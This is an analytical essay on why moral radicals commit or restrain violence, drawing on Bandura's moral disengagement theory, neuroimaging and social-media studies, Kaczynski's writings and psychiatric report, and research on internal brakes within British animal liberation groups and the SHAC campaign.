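The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the disengagement account. He observed that people usually avoid doing what they consider wrong because they expect to feel guilt or self-contempt. *Moral disengagement* is his term for the mental steps by which people stop applying their moral standards to some of their actions, though they keep those standards and may follow them scrupulously in the rest of their lives. Bandura described eight of these steps, and examples of all of them are easy to find in the words of violent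 radicals.

Some of the steps change how the act looks. In *moral justification*, people present the harm as serving a worthy purpose, as Hill did when he said that at least no more babies would die at the clinic that day. In *euphemistic labelling*, they give the act a milder name. The Earth Liberation Front, notorious for firebombing businesses, called itself "a non-violent organization" in a 2001 text quoted in Fleming's *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024). In *advantageous comparison*, people compare the act with something worse. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, conceded in his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), that the collapse of industrial society would be very painful, but argued that it had better come soon because the collapse of a bigger system would be worse.

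People can also play down their own part in the harm. In *displacement of responsibility*, they blame someone else for the decision. Kaczynski wrote that publishers would probably have rejected his manifesto if he had never done anything violent. To get its message to the public, he continued, "we've had to kill people" (*Unabomber Condensed*, Agenda Publications). By writing "had to", he put the blame on the publishers. *Diffusion of responsibility* spreads the blame across a group, so that no member feels fully responsible. Kaczynski worked alone, but he wrote as "we" and signed himself "FC", for Freedom Club. Posing as a group also helped to disguise him, so it is weak evidence of how he saw his own responsibility.

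Another step is *disregarding or distorting the consequences*. In 1985 one of Kaczynski's bombs killed Hugh Scrutton, who ran a computer shop in Sacramento. Kaczynski wrote in his journal that this was a "humane way to eliminate somebody" and that Scrutton had probably felt nothing. He had no way of knowing, because someone who leaves or posts a bomb does not have to watch it explode. In 1994 he killed Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, whose widow saw the result. The Los Angeles Times reported her court testimony in *Unrepentant Unabomber Gets 4 Life Sentences*. She said that she and their 15-month-old daughter had been in the kitchen that morning and had just gone to the living room for a toy tea party when the bomb exploded.

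The last two steps concern the victim. *Dehumanisation* means treating the victim as less than human. Ulrike Meinhof, a founder of the Red Army Faction in West Germany, said in 1970 that a man in police uniform was a pig and not a human being, and that of course people could shoot at him. *Attribution of blame* means holding victims responsible for their own injuries. In 1995 Kaczynski wrote to David Gelernter, a computer scientist he had maimed with a bomb two years earlier. He said that anyone with brains would have known better than to open an unexpected package from a stranger.

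Experimenters have tested parts of Bandura's theory on behaviour as well as opinion. In 1975 Bandura, Underwood and Fromson had students give what they thought were electric shocks to groups of people who made bad decisions. The students chose stronger shocks after overhearing someone describe the group as animal-like, and when they shared responsibility for the shock with others. Nobody received a shock, and the students, unlike terrorists, had an experimenter's permission.

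Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) studied people who really do kill by surveying prison staff, including members of execution teams, in three southern US states. The team members were more likely than guards who took no part to justify executions, disclaim personal responsibility and dehumanise prisoners. These killings were legal, though, and the team members may have developed these attitudes after taking the job. Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel (2014) combined 27 samples totalling 17,776 children and adolescents and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggressive behaviour such as bullying. A correlation of that size accounts for about 8% of the differences between people in such behaviour (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

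The two accounts overlap at moral justification. When Hill said that he was protecting children, he may have been silencing his conscience, as Bandura would suggest, or obeying it, as Fiske and Rai would. The other seven steps are more useful for telling the accounts apart, because someone who sincerely thinks a killing is right has less need to rename it or blame somebody else for it.

The intended audience also matters. A radical may use a euphemism in a press release to influence the public, but one in a private diary suggests that the writer needed it. If the diary entry was written after the killing, it may show only how the killer coped afterward.

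### A brain-scan study of approval

Workman and colleagues used brain scans to test two hypotheses that resemble these accounts. If moral conviction suspends the rule against violence, strong conviction should go with less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that people use to apply social rules and restrain themselves. If conviction instead makes violence for the cause seem valuable, it should go with more activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two areas involved in reward.

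The researchers recruited 41 adults in and around Chicago. They excluded the seven who were not liberals, who were too few to analyse, and two who moved their heads too much. The remaining 32 lay in a scanner and looked at photographs of violent protests. Before each photograph they read what the protesters supposedly supported or opposed. The researchers had edited out banners and slogans and paired photographs with causes at random, so any difference in response came from the supposed cause and not from the violence itself. Participants then rated how appropriate the violence was, from 1 to 7.

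When the protesters were supposedly on the participant's side, higher ratings were associated with more activity in both reward areas. Stronger conviction about the issue was associated with more activity in the ventral striatum but not in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and it had no detectable link to activity in the dorsolateral area. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago study explores neural mechanisms behind support political violence*, Decety said it was "almost as if the violence was a 'valuable' thing".

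That favours the duty account, but only slightly. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, the brain uses the same system to track moral values as every other kind of reward. A scan therefore cannot distinguish someone who thinks the violence is right from someone who enjoys seeing the other side get hurt. Workman and colleagues also acknowledge that their study may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change in the dorsolateral area. One of their results fits the disengagement account better. Participants with stronger convictions responded less to violence by their own side (a correlation of −0.49) in the amygdala, which is involved in reacting to harm. The researchers took this to mean that these participants found the violence less repellent.

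The study gives little reason to think that conviction made people approve of violence. The correlation between participants' convictions and their ratings was only about 0.12 in size, and if there were no real link, one at least that large would appear by chance about half the time. But in a sample of 32, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. A chart in the same paper does show that the most convinced participants were the most tolerant of violence by their own side. The results are therefore not entirely consistent, and they come only from young liberals looking at pictures.

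### Moral language and violent protest

In *Moralization in Social Networks and the Emergence of Violence during Protests* (2018), Mooijman, Hoover and three colleagues looked for a link with real violence. They collected 18 million tweets from the spring of 2015, when people in Baltimore and other cities were protesting over the death of Freddie Gray, who had been fatally injured in police custody. Trained coders marked 4,800 tweets as moral or not, and the researchers used these to train a neural network to classify the rest.

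On the four days with violent protests, people posted 1.88 times as many moral tweets as on days without protests. Peaceful protests made no clear difference. Because people may tweet in moral terms after seeing a riot on the news, the researchers compared tweets and arrests in Baltimore hour by hour to find out which came first. When the average number of moral tweets over four hours was one standard deviation higher, on a logarithmic scale, police made about 27% more arrests in the next hour.

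This is suggestive, as Mooijman and Hoover say, but not conclusive. Arrests also predicted later moral tweets, so each may have increased the other, or events in the streets may have caused both. Police can arrest peaceful people and fail to arrest violent ones. And the people who tweeted about injustice may not have been the ones who committed violence.

The researchers then ran three survey experiments about the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. In the first, 275 people rated how much they saw protesting against the far right as a moral issue (from 1 to 5) and how acceptable they found violence against far-right protesters (from 1 to 7). Each extra point of moral conviction was associated with 0.22 points more acceptance of violence, or a difference of 0.88 points between the least and most convinced. The average acceptance rating was 2.74, well on the disapproving side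 of the scale. Judging by the reported statistics, conviction accounted for only about 4% of the differences in acceptance.

In the other two experiments, the researchers told some participants that most Americans shared their moral values about the protest, and told others that few did.

| | 201 people | 289 people |
|---|---|---|
| Extra acceptance per point of conviction, when told that most Americans agreed | 0.52 | 0.49 |
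| The same, when told that few agreed | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Conviction made a difference only when participants thought that others shared their views. The contrast just reached statistical significance in the smaller experiment (p = 0.049) but was much clearer in the larger one (p = 0.001). Participants who were told that most people agreed with them also became more certain of their views, which explained part of the effect.

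Hill doesn't fit this finding easily, because he knew that most Americans, and most of his own movement, rejected his view. Perhaps the agreement of the two dozen or so pastors and activists who signed his statement was enough for him.

### Approving of violence and committing it

None of the participants in these surveys and scans hit anyone. Researchers ask about approval because they can measure it safely in a few minutes, but approval is a poor proxy for action. Even among the US Muslims who told pollsters that jihad was a personal obligation, fewer than one in 600 acted.

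Workman and colleagues make a related complaint about older research in moral psychology, which relied heavily on imaginary dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. They point out that people's answers predict real behaviour badly. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), which they cite, participants had to decide whether one live mouse or five would get an electric shock, and their answers to trolley problems did not predict their decisions. Photographs of real protests are more lifelike than trolley problems, but participants who rate them by pressing a button still risk nothing and hurt nobody.

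The 2026 study of climate supporters adds to the doubt, since conviction poorly predicted even who intended to break the law or use violence. So there is fair but patchy evidence that conviction makes people more tolerant of violence, and little evidence that it makes them violent.

The disengagement account has slightly better evidence on this point, because some of it concerns what people did. But giving shocks in a laboratory, bullying at school and carrying out lawful executions are very different from bombing a stranger. A better test of both accounts would measure conviction and disengagement in radicals before any of them attacked, but attackers are so rare that hardly anyone could run it. Researchers mostly have to study people who have already killed, and few of those people left as much private writing as Kaczynski.

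### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, before moving in 1971 to a one-room cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted 16 bombs, aimed mostly at people connected with science, technology and business. The Washington Post and the New York Times printed his manifesto in September 1995 after he promised to stop the bombings if they did. His brother recognised the ideas in it, and police arrested Kaczynski the following April. He pleaded guilty, and in May 1998 a judge gave him four consecutive life sentences plus 30 years, according to the National Archives' *Insight into the Unabomber Case from the Files of its Lead Prosecutor* (2023).

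#### The published argument

Kaczynski's manifesto is a long argument that modern technology destroys freedom. He wrote that a technological society must regulate people closely to function, and that distant officials and executives make the decisions that shape each person's life. In his view, nobody chooses this, because each new device looks harmless or useful on its own. When cars first appeared, for instance, nobody had to own one. But cities spread out until people could no longer walk to work and had to have a car.

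He thought that reform was hopeless and that only a revolution against the entire industrial system would work. In his view, small reforms would soon be undone, and any reform large enough to last would change the whole of society unpredictably, so reformers would not dare to try it. Nor could people keep the good parts of technology and drop the rest. Modern medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computer science, which depend on a rich industrial economy.

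But the manifesto contains very little argument for killing anyone. In paragraph 4, Kaczynski says the revolution "may or may not make use of violence". He argues at length that technology is a grave wrong and that lawful means will fail, but he says almost nothing about whether his bombs would help or why the decision was his to make. The main reason he gives for the killings is publicity. He also maintains that revolutions always bring changes the revolutionaries neither expected nor wanted, which should have made him doubt that he could foresee the results of his own.

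#### The journals and the psychiatric report

In January 1998 the court had Sally Johnson, a psychiatrist with the federal prison system, examine Kaczynski to assess whether he was fit to stand trial. *Forensic Evaluation* (Johnson, 1998) draws on interviews, Kaczynski's journals and an autobiography he completed in 1979. In these writings he described a lonely adolescence in which other pupils treated him as a freak. In high school and college he was often furious and fantasized about revenge, but he never acted on these fantasies. He explained that he was too strongly "conditioned" against defying authority, and that his fear of being caught was out of all proportion to the danger. As a graduate student at the University of Michigan, he dreamed of killing psychologists who were trying to control his mind. He felt relief in the dreams, though his victims kept coming back to life.

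He dated the change to 1966. He had gone to see a psychiatrist about his wish to become a woman, but left without mentioning it, full of shame and rage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber Psychiatric Report Released*, he wrote that he then burst "like a phoenix" from his despair. "My very hopelessness had liberated me because I no longer cared about death," he explained, and for the first time he felt he could really kill someone. He first thought of killing a person he hated and then himself. Then he decided to try not to get caught, so that he could kill again. He said all this took about as long as walking one block.

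Johnson also reported that Kaczynski damaged equipment near his cabin and set wires and traps to injure people. He planned to mutilate the face of a woman who had lost interest in him. In a journal entry of 6 April 1971, seven years before his first bomb, he called his motive "simply personal revenge" and said he did not expect to accomplish anything. Elsewhere in his journals, he disclaimed "any kind of philosophical or moralistic justification".

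#### The theory as an excuse

Prosecutors argued that Kaczynski killed out of hatred and used the manifesto as cover. The order of events supports them. By his own account he felt ready to kill in 1966, before any of his known writings on technology, and he had already had revenge fantasies for years. Some of the people he wanted to hurt had nothing to do with technology. The Deseret News' *Unabomber Gets 4 Consecutive Life Terms* quotes another journal entry that prosecutors used, in which he wrote "I believe in nothing" and admitted to littering in the woods.

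Johnson's report supports a similar view. She thought he had "intertwined" two sets of beliefs, one about the evils of modern society and one about how his family had wronged him. He could easily redirect his anger from one to the other. If so, industrial society may have been only one of several possible targets.

Kaczynski described this kind of self-deception in other people in his manifesto, though a prosecutor could have accused him of it too. He accused many left-wing activists of using social problems as an excuse for their own hostility. People trained too strictly in morality, he wrote, have to "find moral explanations" for feelings that have nothing to do with morality.

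#### The theory as a motive

Fleming, a political scientist who has studied Kaczynski's papers, thinks that both revenge and ideology motivated Kaczynski. Later in the 1971 entry, Kaczynski wished for revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" and on others who threaten freedom. He wrote that since he could not reach them all, he would have to settle for a little revenge. He predicted that some people would deny that hatred of what was happening to freedom motivated him, and said they would be wrong.

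His use of the word "personal" is also weaker evidence against a political motive than it seems. Kaczynski believed people are basically self-interested. In 1985 he wrote that anyone who takes great risks over social issues has a powerful personal motive, even if they convince themselves they are acting out of pure altruism. Someone who believes this about everyone will call his own motives personal even when they are political.

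The targets are Fleming's best evidence. A grudge can explain why Kaczynski became violent, but not why he bombed scientists and executives he had never met instead of people who had humiliated him. Fleming also argues that Kaczynski's love of wild places was genuine. Kaczynski had written about wilderness as early as 1969, more than 25 years before the manifesto. As for the littering, Edward Abbey, a novelist whom radical environmentalists admired, threw beer cans on the road to make a point about industrial society. Kaczynski wrote to M. K. that he had found that a road had reached one of his favourite places in the forest, and that he stopped at a nearby spring and swore to take revenge for the damage.

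He also seems to have cared a great deal about his argument after his arrest, when it could no longer help him hurt anyone. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*, his lawyers wanted to plead insanity, but he wanted to risk execution so that he could present a political defence based on the manifesto. He would hardly have cared so much about a theory he did not believe, although his motive might have been vanity. He had worried for years that people would dismiss him as a "sickie", the word he used in a journal entry quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Kaczynski Wrote of Plans to Kill, U.S. Says* (1997).

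Johnson's diagnosis complicates both readings. She provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia but found him fit for trial. She thought his beliefs about technology and his family could both count as delusions, partly because he did not question them when he met new information. That is a poor test on its own, because many people with strong moral convictions do the same. The legal scholar Michael Mello, who corresponded with him extensively, called the evidence for serious mental illness "surprisingly flimsy". Fleming agrees that there is little sign of psychosis and regards his ideas as no more delusional than those of other radicals.

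#### How well the two accounts fit him

Most plausibly, hatred made Kaczynski willing to kill, and the theory gave him a class of enemies and a reason to keep going for 17 years. Without the theory he might well have hurt someone, perhaps the woman who rejected him or a neighbour who walked into one of his wires, but he seems much less likely to have posted a bomb to an advertising executive in New Jersey.

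The duty account fits him badly, at least in Skitka's version. He denied in private that he was acting for the good of the human race, and he described killing as something he wanted to do, not as a duty to anyone. Fiske and Rai could still call his violence moral because he was taking revenge, but their definition would then cover almost any revenge killing.

More evidence is available for Bandura's account, because Kaczynski provides examples of many of its eight steps, though most come from texts he wrote for other people or after he had begun to kill. In his description of 1966, however, he had held back out of training and fear, and he lost the fear when he stopped caring whether he lived. By that account, he did not persuade himself that killing was acceptable or that his victims were less than human. Bandura's theory is about people who keep their moral standards and find ways around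 them, whereas Kaczynski seems to have regarded the standards themselves as a restraint imposed on him.

But he wrote that description years later and may have tidied it up. His promise to stop bombing if newspapers printed the manifesto could have been a better test of what he wanted, since a man who cared only about revenge would have had little reason to keep it. He sent no more bombs in the seven months before his arrest, but he had gone longer without sending one in the past, and the FBI found another bomb in his cabin, ready to post.

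## How radical movements limit their own violence

Kaczynski had no comrades to tell him that he was going too far. Most moral radicals who break the law belong to a movement, and its other members also face the consequences. In *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2019) observe that few if any groups carry out as much violence as they seem capable of. Police and courts are part of the reason. The researchers attribute another part to *internal brakes*, the practices by which members limit their own group's violence.

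Busher and his co-authors count as internal brakes only what members do to influence one another, because outsiders can observe that, whereas private qualms often leave no trace. A brake can be a written rule, an insult in a newsletter or a refusal to pay somebody's legal costs. The researchers define *escalation* as a group's move to more serious violence than it has used before. Street brawlers might escalate by bringing weapons to a fist fight, and al-Qaeda by bombing a mosque.

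### Three movements and twenty brakes

The researchers chose three movements with little in common. Jihadists in Britain and abroad, whom they studied from 2005 to 2016, killed many people and defended the killings. The British extreme right of the 1990s fought often but rarely killed. British animal liberationists, from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s, destroyed a lot of property while calling themselves non-violent.

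The researchers searched memoirs, movement magazines, court records and internal letters for moments when a member warned against escalation, tried to stop it or criticised it afterwards. They sorted these practices into types, tested the types against all three movements and earlier scholarship, and went through fifteen versions of the typology. The final version has 20 specific brakes, grouped under five "logics", or kinds of reasoning.

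| Logic | Specific brakes |
|---|---|
| Strategic: what works? | Doubting that the group could win a violent struggle, or fearing a crackdown; fearing the loss of public support; courting useful allies who dislike violence; seeing a political opening for peaceful methods; believing that milder methods, or the present level of violence, are enough |
| Moral: what is right? | Upholding general norms against violence; ruling out certain people as targets |
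| Self-image: what sort of group are we? | Telling stories about the group's restraint; keeping a distance from more violent groups; punishing members who go too far and respecting those who do not; expecting little violence |
| Definition of opponents: who is against us? | Refusing to generalise about opponents; seeing more of the public as possible converts; putting little pressure on members to drop outside friends; hesitating to treat the police as the enemy |
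| Organisation: how does the group run? | Investing little in the means of violence; putting modest goals first; keeping up places where moderates and militants can argue; worrying that violence will cost members their influence; spending energy on feuds with rivals |

Something can limit a movement's violence without being admirable. Infighting in Combat 18, a violent offshoot of the British National Party, became so severe that in 1997 its leader killed a friend of his main rival. A former senior member thought this death had "probably saved lives" because it ended the group's plans for a race war. In 2013, al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, published guidelines on whom fighters could not attack, and al-Qaeda continued to kill people the guidelines did not protect.

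The typology describes brakes on violence but does not measure how well they work. If a movement's magazine prints many articles against bombing, the movement may firmly oppose it, or some members may be about to start. People also denounce violence in public to avoid police attention. For the animal liberation case, CREST, the British research centre that funded the project, lists only three interviews, with two former activists and an academic. The rest of the evidence came from published material, much of it by activists with reputations to protect.

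### The Animal Liberation Front and its offshoots

*The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019), the long report of the same project, gives the fullest history of these brakes in British animal liberation. It begins with Ronnie Lee and Cliff Goodman, who disrupted fox hunts with the Hunt Saboteurs Association. They were frustrated by slow progress and by a commitment to non-violence that made saboteurs easy targets for hunt supporters. In 1972 they founded the Band of Mercy, whose members damaged hunt vehicles and, a year later, set fire to a laboratory under construction. Lee went to prison and, after his release in 1976, founded the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) with about 30 others.

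Any group of vegetarians or vegans may act in the ALF's name if they follow its guidelines, which require taking "all precautions not to harm any animal (human or otherwise)".

Activists who wanted to go further used other names. The Animal Rights Militia sent letter bombs to the leaders of the main political parties in 1982 and later claimed responsibility for bombs at scientists' homes and under their cars. In 1989 and 1990 bombers set off three high-explosive bombs, two of them under the cars of a vet and a Bristol University scientist. The last one injured a baby. The Independent called the injuries serious, but Busher and colleagues write that none of the three bombs seriously injured anyone.

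The Justice Department, which openly said it wanted to hurt people, claimed 31 attacks in 1993 and about 100 in 1994. One of its letter bombs injured a secretary at a ferry company. The Independent also reported four unclaimed letter bombs with the group's hallmarks in a single day, two of them addressed to senior politicians. None of these attacks killed anyone.

### The five logics in practice

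Strategic brakes on violence work when members persuade one another that it will hurt them more than it helps. In 1991 an 18-year-old hunt saboteur, Mike Hill, died after falling from a hunt supporter's vehicle. Activists' vigil outside the driver's house turned into a raid and ended in many arrests. Two years later 15-year-old Tom Worby died under a huntsman's truck. Many saboteurs wanted revenge, but the local ones asked for calm because they would have to face the consequences, and nobody retaliated. Keith Mann, an ALF activist whose memoir describes both deaths, wondered whether not retaliating had made saboteurs more vulnerable.

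Activists who limit their violence for strategic reasons can drop that limit as soon as they expect another strategy to work better. In the early 1980s, groups called Animal Liberation Leagues raided laboratories in daylight, sometimes with hundreds of people, to collect evidence while doing little damage. The raids attracted public sympathy, and one led to a successful summons against the Royal College of Surgeons over badly ventilated cages. Then the police began making mass arrests. *Against All Odds* (Roberts 1986), a history from inside the movement, lists 25 activists who received prison terms of six months to two and a half years. The activists decided that open raids were too risky and returned to working in secret. Lee once said it was only "a matter of tactics" that the ALF had not killed anyone, which gives potential victims little protection because tactics can change.

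Moral brakes are norms that require members to justify violence or that put certain people off limits. Several activists wrote that they had called off arson attacks because the fire might spread. In 1990 Robin Webb, later a press officer for the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), objected to all arson because nobody can check every corner of a building for mice, rats and spiders. The pacifist magazine *Peace News* withdrew the postal address it had lent to the ALF's supporters, saying that "humans are animals too, even vivisectors".

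Activists could get round these norms by defining violence narrowly. Many counted only injury to a living body as violence, so burning down a shop or terrifying a family could still count as non-violent. Mann wrote that he had joined the ALF because he objected so strongly to violence. Others conceded that their actions were violent but called them a last resort.

People may also hold back because an act is not the sort of thing their group does, without having to calculate its effects or argue about its morality. This kind of restraint, based on self-image, was much more common in animal liberation than in the other two movements. Activists compared themselves to Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and their accounts of raids dwelt on the care they had taken. Mann describes watching laboratory workers from a roof and thinking how easily he and his friends could have hurt them. But militants could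 choose other heroes, such as the suffragettes, or act under a new name that had no peaceful reputation to protect.

The ALF's guidelines tell activists never to generalise about opponents, which is an example of the fourth kind of restraint on violence. After saboteurs had pressed one hunt in north-west England for years, its members saw little point in beating them up. Mann could go there alone and unharmed, a few hunters bought him drinks, and one told him the meet dates by telephone. Saboteurs who did not expect a beating had less reason to turn up in large numbers, which made fights even less likely. Yet the movement often portrayed animal researchers as Nazi doctors or as perverts who enjoyed making animals suffer. Activists who accept that description have little reason to ask which researchers might be open to persuasion.

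The last group of limits depends on how a movement is organised. Militant activists set up the magazine *Arkangel* in 1989 to unite the movement, and moderates used it to criticise bombing to the readers most likely to try it. But such criticism works only on people who care what other readers think. Barry Horne, whose fires caused an estimated £3 million of damage on the Isle of Wight, and Gurjeet Aujla, who sent the letter bomb to the ferry company, both worked largely alone. No committee could overrule them, which is a persistent weakness of leaderless resistance.

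### The pub fire and the letter bombs

In 1995 activists petrol-bombed the White Hart, a pub in Henfield, Sussex, because two men in the live-animal export trade drank there. The landlord and his family were in their flat upstairs. The Animal Liberation Front's supporters' group normally gave money to activists facing trial, and the promise of this money had encouraged young people with no criminal record to take risks. After a long argument, members voted narrowly to refuse the White Hart defendants money and offer them only moral support.

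This is the clearest case of punishment that Busher and colleagues found in the movement. They report that no similar attack followed and think the decision may have dissuaded others. But nobody knows whether anyone was planning another pub fire, and the close vote suggests that nearly half of the voters would have paid.

The story also rests on Mann's memoir. The Independent reported that he had admitted attempted arson and possessing explosive substances, so he was hardly a neutral witness. According to the Hunt Saboteurs Association, he received a 14-year sentence after his recapture in April 1994, served about seven years and wrote the book in prison. He must therefore have learned of the debate from others.

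The letter bombs and car bombs caused longer quarrels. After the high-explosive attacks of 1989 and 1990, *Arkangel* printed letters expressing shock and disgust, and even Lee suggested that the bombers had gone beyond legitimate action. Nobody in the movement used such bombs again. But the Justice Department began its campaign three years later, so the outcry may have discouraged one type of weapon but not attempts to injure opponents.

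Senior ALF activists condemned the Justice Department too, although the two groups were not fully separate. Webb, who had worried about spiders in burning buildings, was now the contact for the Justice Department, which sent letter bombs. He told The Independent that, as far as he knew, no one else in the ALF had received its messages, and he did not deny that the groups might overlap.

The ALF's supporters were just as inconsistent about the Animal Rights Militia. Their bulletin printed the group's threats without comment, then printed letters from readers who called its members "wankers" with ludicrous fantasies. In 1981 Lee had written that the ALF should keep its policy against violence for tactical reasons, but that nothing stopped people from setting up new groups without one. If activists took his advice, condemning the new groups would protect the ALF's reputation but make nobody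 safer. Busher and colleagues reply that physical attacks on people stayed rare for the next 30 years, so the brake probably prevented some violence instead of only shifting it to groups with other names. That is plausible, but attacks could have stayed rare for other reasons.

Animal Aid, a more moderate organisation, responded to an arson campaign by the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) by asking its local groups to cut ties with anyone who supported the ALF. Cutting ties makes the limit clear to everyone, but it also leaves fewer people to restrain the militants. When the British National Party banned Combat 18, for example, moderates lost what influence they had over it, and it became more violent.

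### Why the same brake can hold or fail

Two years after publishing the typology, Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021) tried to explain how a brake changes what people do. *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* describes four mechanisms. Members can make rules and punish those who break them. They can change how others see the struggle, for instance by convincing them that the public is on their side. They can avoid acquiring weapons and skills, which makes violence harder to choose later. And they can give one another a way to back out without losing face.

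Many members of violent groups are afraid of violence or uneasy about it, but do not want to look like cowards. If the group admires discipline or mercy, a frightened member can pull out of an attack and give one of these as his reason. Few activists admit to this in their memoirs, so the evidence for it is thin.

In all three movements, rules limiting violence were much easier to find than punishments for breaking them. Many rules allowed violence only under certain conditions, such as in self-defence or as a last resort. Leaders have good reasons to like such rules, which keep the peace between moderates and militants while maintaining a threat against opponents. The danger is that someone can claim that the condition has been met. Al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist group, had long avoided direct association with terrorism. When Islamic State declared a caliphate, the group's activists embraced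 violence, arguing that the caliphate provided the religious authority for it.

Members of radical movements may restrain violence while debating general strategy, planning a particular action or carrying it out, or just after someone has gone too far. In 1984 Kerry Noble, a leading member of an American extremist group, was about to bomb a church in Kansas City because its congregation was gay. He looked at the people around him, saw that they were no different from himself and gave up the plan, though nobody in his group had told him to stop.

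The researchers found a surprising number of brakes in the aftermath of violence, perhaps partly because people denounce an attack to avoid blame for it. But arguments about an attack can also affect whether a new level of violence becomes normal. Islamic State supporters in one British group on the messaging service Telegram recoiled when the organization murdered Alan Henning, an aid worker. They then concentrated on police officers and soldiers as possible targets, but went on planning an attack.

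### Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty

The Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) campaign offers a longer test of restraint, because its members were under great pressure to escalate. It began in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contractor for animal experiments. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) draws on interviews with 20 of its organisers, most of whom had been to prison for their activism. The study also uses interviews with a Huntingdon director, two police representatives, a defence lawyer and an opponent of the campaign, along with notes from seven weeks of trials and a large collection of documents.

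SHAC had an open side and a secret one. The open organisation, SHAC UK, researched the company's shareholders, customers and suppliers, and published their details. Other people then decided how to use them. Some demonstrated or wrote letters, while underground cells, many of them using the ALF's name, damaged property and made threats. The trials showed that some people were involved in both sides.

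#### Early success, 1999 to 2001

The campaign against Huntingdon began milder than much of what had come before. Activists camped outside directors' homes and chained themselves to things, and the underground cells also turned away from the letter bombs of the early 1990s. An activist whom the researchers call Dave gave an example of why nobody saw a need for bombs. He said ten people went to a London company's champagne reception, where one of them kicked over a table. The next day, he said, the *Financial Times* reported that witnesses had been terrified and that the company had dropped Huntingdon.

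By early 2001 Huntingdon was close to collapse. An American investment firm rescued it in January, and the Bank of England stepped in in July. In February three masked men beat the managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home, and the marketing director, Andrew Gay, was also attacked on his doorstep. SHAC UK's spokesperson condemned the assaults. According to *Criminality in the Environmental and Animal Rights Movements*, Lee instead said that Cass "got off lightly". In November a court jailed SHAC's three founders for their part in the campaign.

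#### Escalation, 2002 to 2007

Activists and the state escalated in response to each other. Parliament passed new laws and police assigned more officers to the case. Some activists set fire to cars in driveways, threatened to harm people's children and told neighbours that their targets were paedophiles. The drug industry's trade association counted threatening visits to the homes of 32 company directors in the first three months of 2004, compared with 10 in all of 2003. It also recorded nine incidents with incendiary devices between 2005 and 2007.

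In 2004 activists from outside the campaign dug up the body of a woman whose son-in-law was a partner in a guinea-pig farm, and refused to return it until the farm stopped breeding animals for experiments. The owners eventually gave in. Dave called the theft a "master stroke" in the short term and a public relations disaster in the long term. British activists did not repeat it even though it had worked, which suggests an internal limit. That limit did not hold in Switzerland, where in 2009 someone desecrated the family grave of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, stole his mother's ashes and left a slogan against Huntingdon.

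#### Decline, 2008 to 2014

On 1 May 2007, 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in three countries and arrested the founders along with 27 others. The campaign continued but was shrinking. Some activists wanted to take it entirely underground, and in mainland Europe attacks with fire and explosives increased in 2009. After one such attack, a group announced that it was prepared to do physical harm.

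Most British activists instead promoted veganism or turned to "open rescues", in which people take animals without hiding their identity. Activists have continued to take animals from laboratory suppliers. In March 2026 a jury acquitted five people over the removal of 18 beagle puppies from a breeder (UK Human Rights Blog, *Activists cleared of “burglary” after rescuing beagle puppies bred for laboratory testing*, 2026). When SHAC closed in 2014, more than 250 companies had cut their links with Huntingdon, which was still in business, and the campaign had killed nobody.

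#### Two kinds of restraint

Ellefsen and Busher distinguish restraint that depends on circumstances from restraint built into a campaign's logic. SHAC's early restraint depended on circumstances, because activists were mild while they thought they were winning. Once they stopped winning and police began arresting people for shouting outside laboratories, some concluded that they might as well do something worse. The campaign's final turn away from militancy also depended on circumstances, since it came from defeat and a new belief that activists needed public support.

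The limit on serious violence against people was harder to abandon, because killing would have turned SHAC into a very different campaign. SHAC aimed to make Huntingdon unprofitable, which did not require killing anyone. It also needed an open organisation that could raise money and draw crowds, which a murder would have wrecked. Activists on both sides of the campaign said they wanted to spare all animals, including humans. This explains how the limit could hold for 13 more years after the other form of restraint gave way in 2001.

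The evidence for this deeper limit is mostly indirect. The interviewees said little about why they did not kill, and Ellefsen and Busher take this to mean that the answer was too obvious to mention. But the two researchers had not asked about restraint, and most of the activists they interviewed came from the open side. The argument also risks being circular if the absence of killing is both the evidence for a deep limit and what the limit explains. Activists' reactions after someone had gone too far are better evidence. SHAC UK denounced the beating of Cass, and activists who argued for hurting people met criticism from much of the movement.

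#### How much policing and luck explain

Policing explains the campaign's decline well. Both lawful and unlawful protests fell steadily between 2006 and 2010, as heavy sentences accumulated. Police also prevented some attacks planned within the wider movement. The Independent reported a seven-year sentence for Anthony Humphries, an electrician who had planned to firebomb drug companies.

Policing is a poor explanation for the lack of killing when the campaign was at its height. Rebecka, a former organiser, recalled that underground attacks became more frequent and serious as the authorities clamped down on open protest. A person who already risks years in prison for arson also has less to lose by going further. Murder would still have brought a life sentence and a far larger manhunt, so fear of the law may explain some of the restraint that Ellefsen and Busher attribute to the campaign's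 logic.

At the end of the campaign, fear and internal restraint probably worked together. Joan, another organiser, put the change down to "massive blatant fear". Busher and colleagues use this period as an example of saving face. Activists who stopped because they feared the police and prison could say, perhaps sincerely, that the movement needed to win over the public, and so avoid feeling like deserters.

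Luck mattered most in the bombings and fires. Busher and colleagues concede that the absence of deaths was sometimes due more to luck than to careful planning. The family above the White Hart survived. In 1987 activists burned down a department store in Luton whose sprinklers happened to be out of action for repairs.

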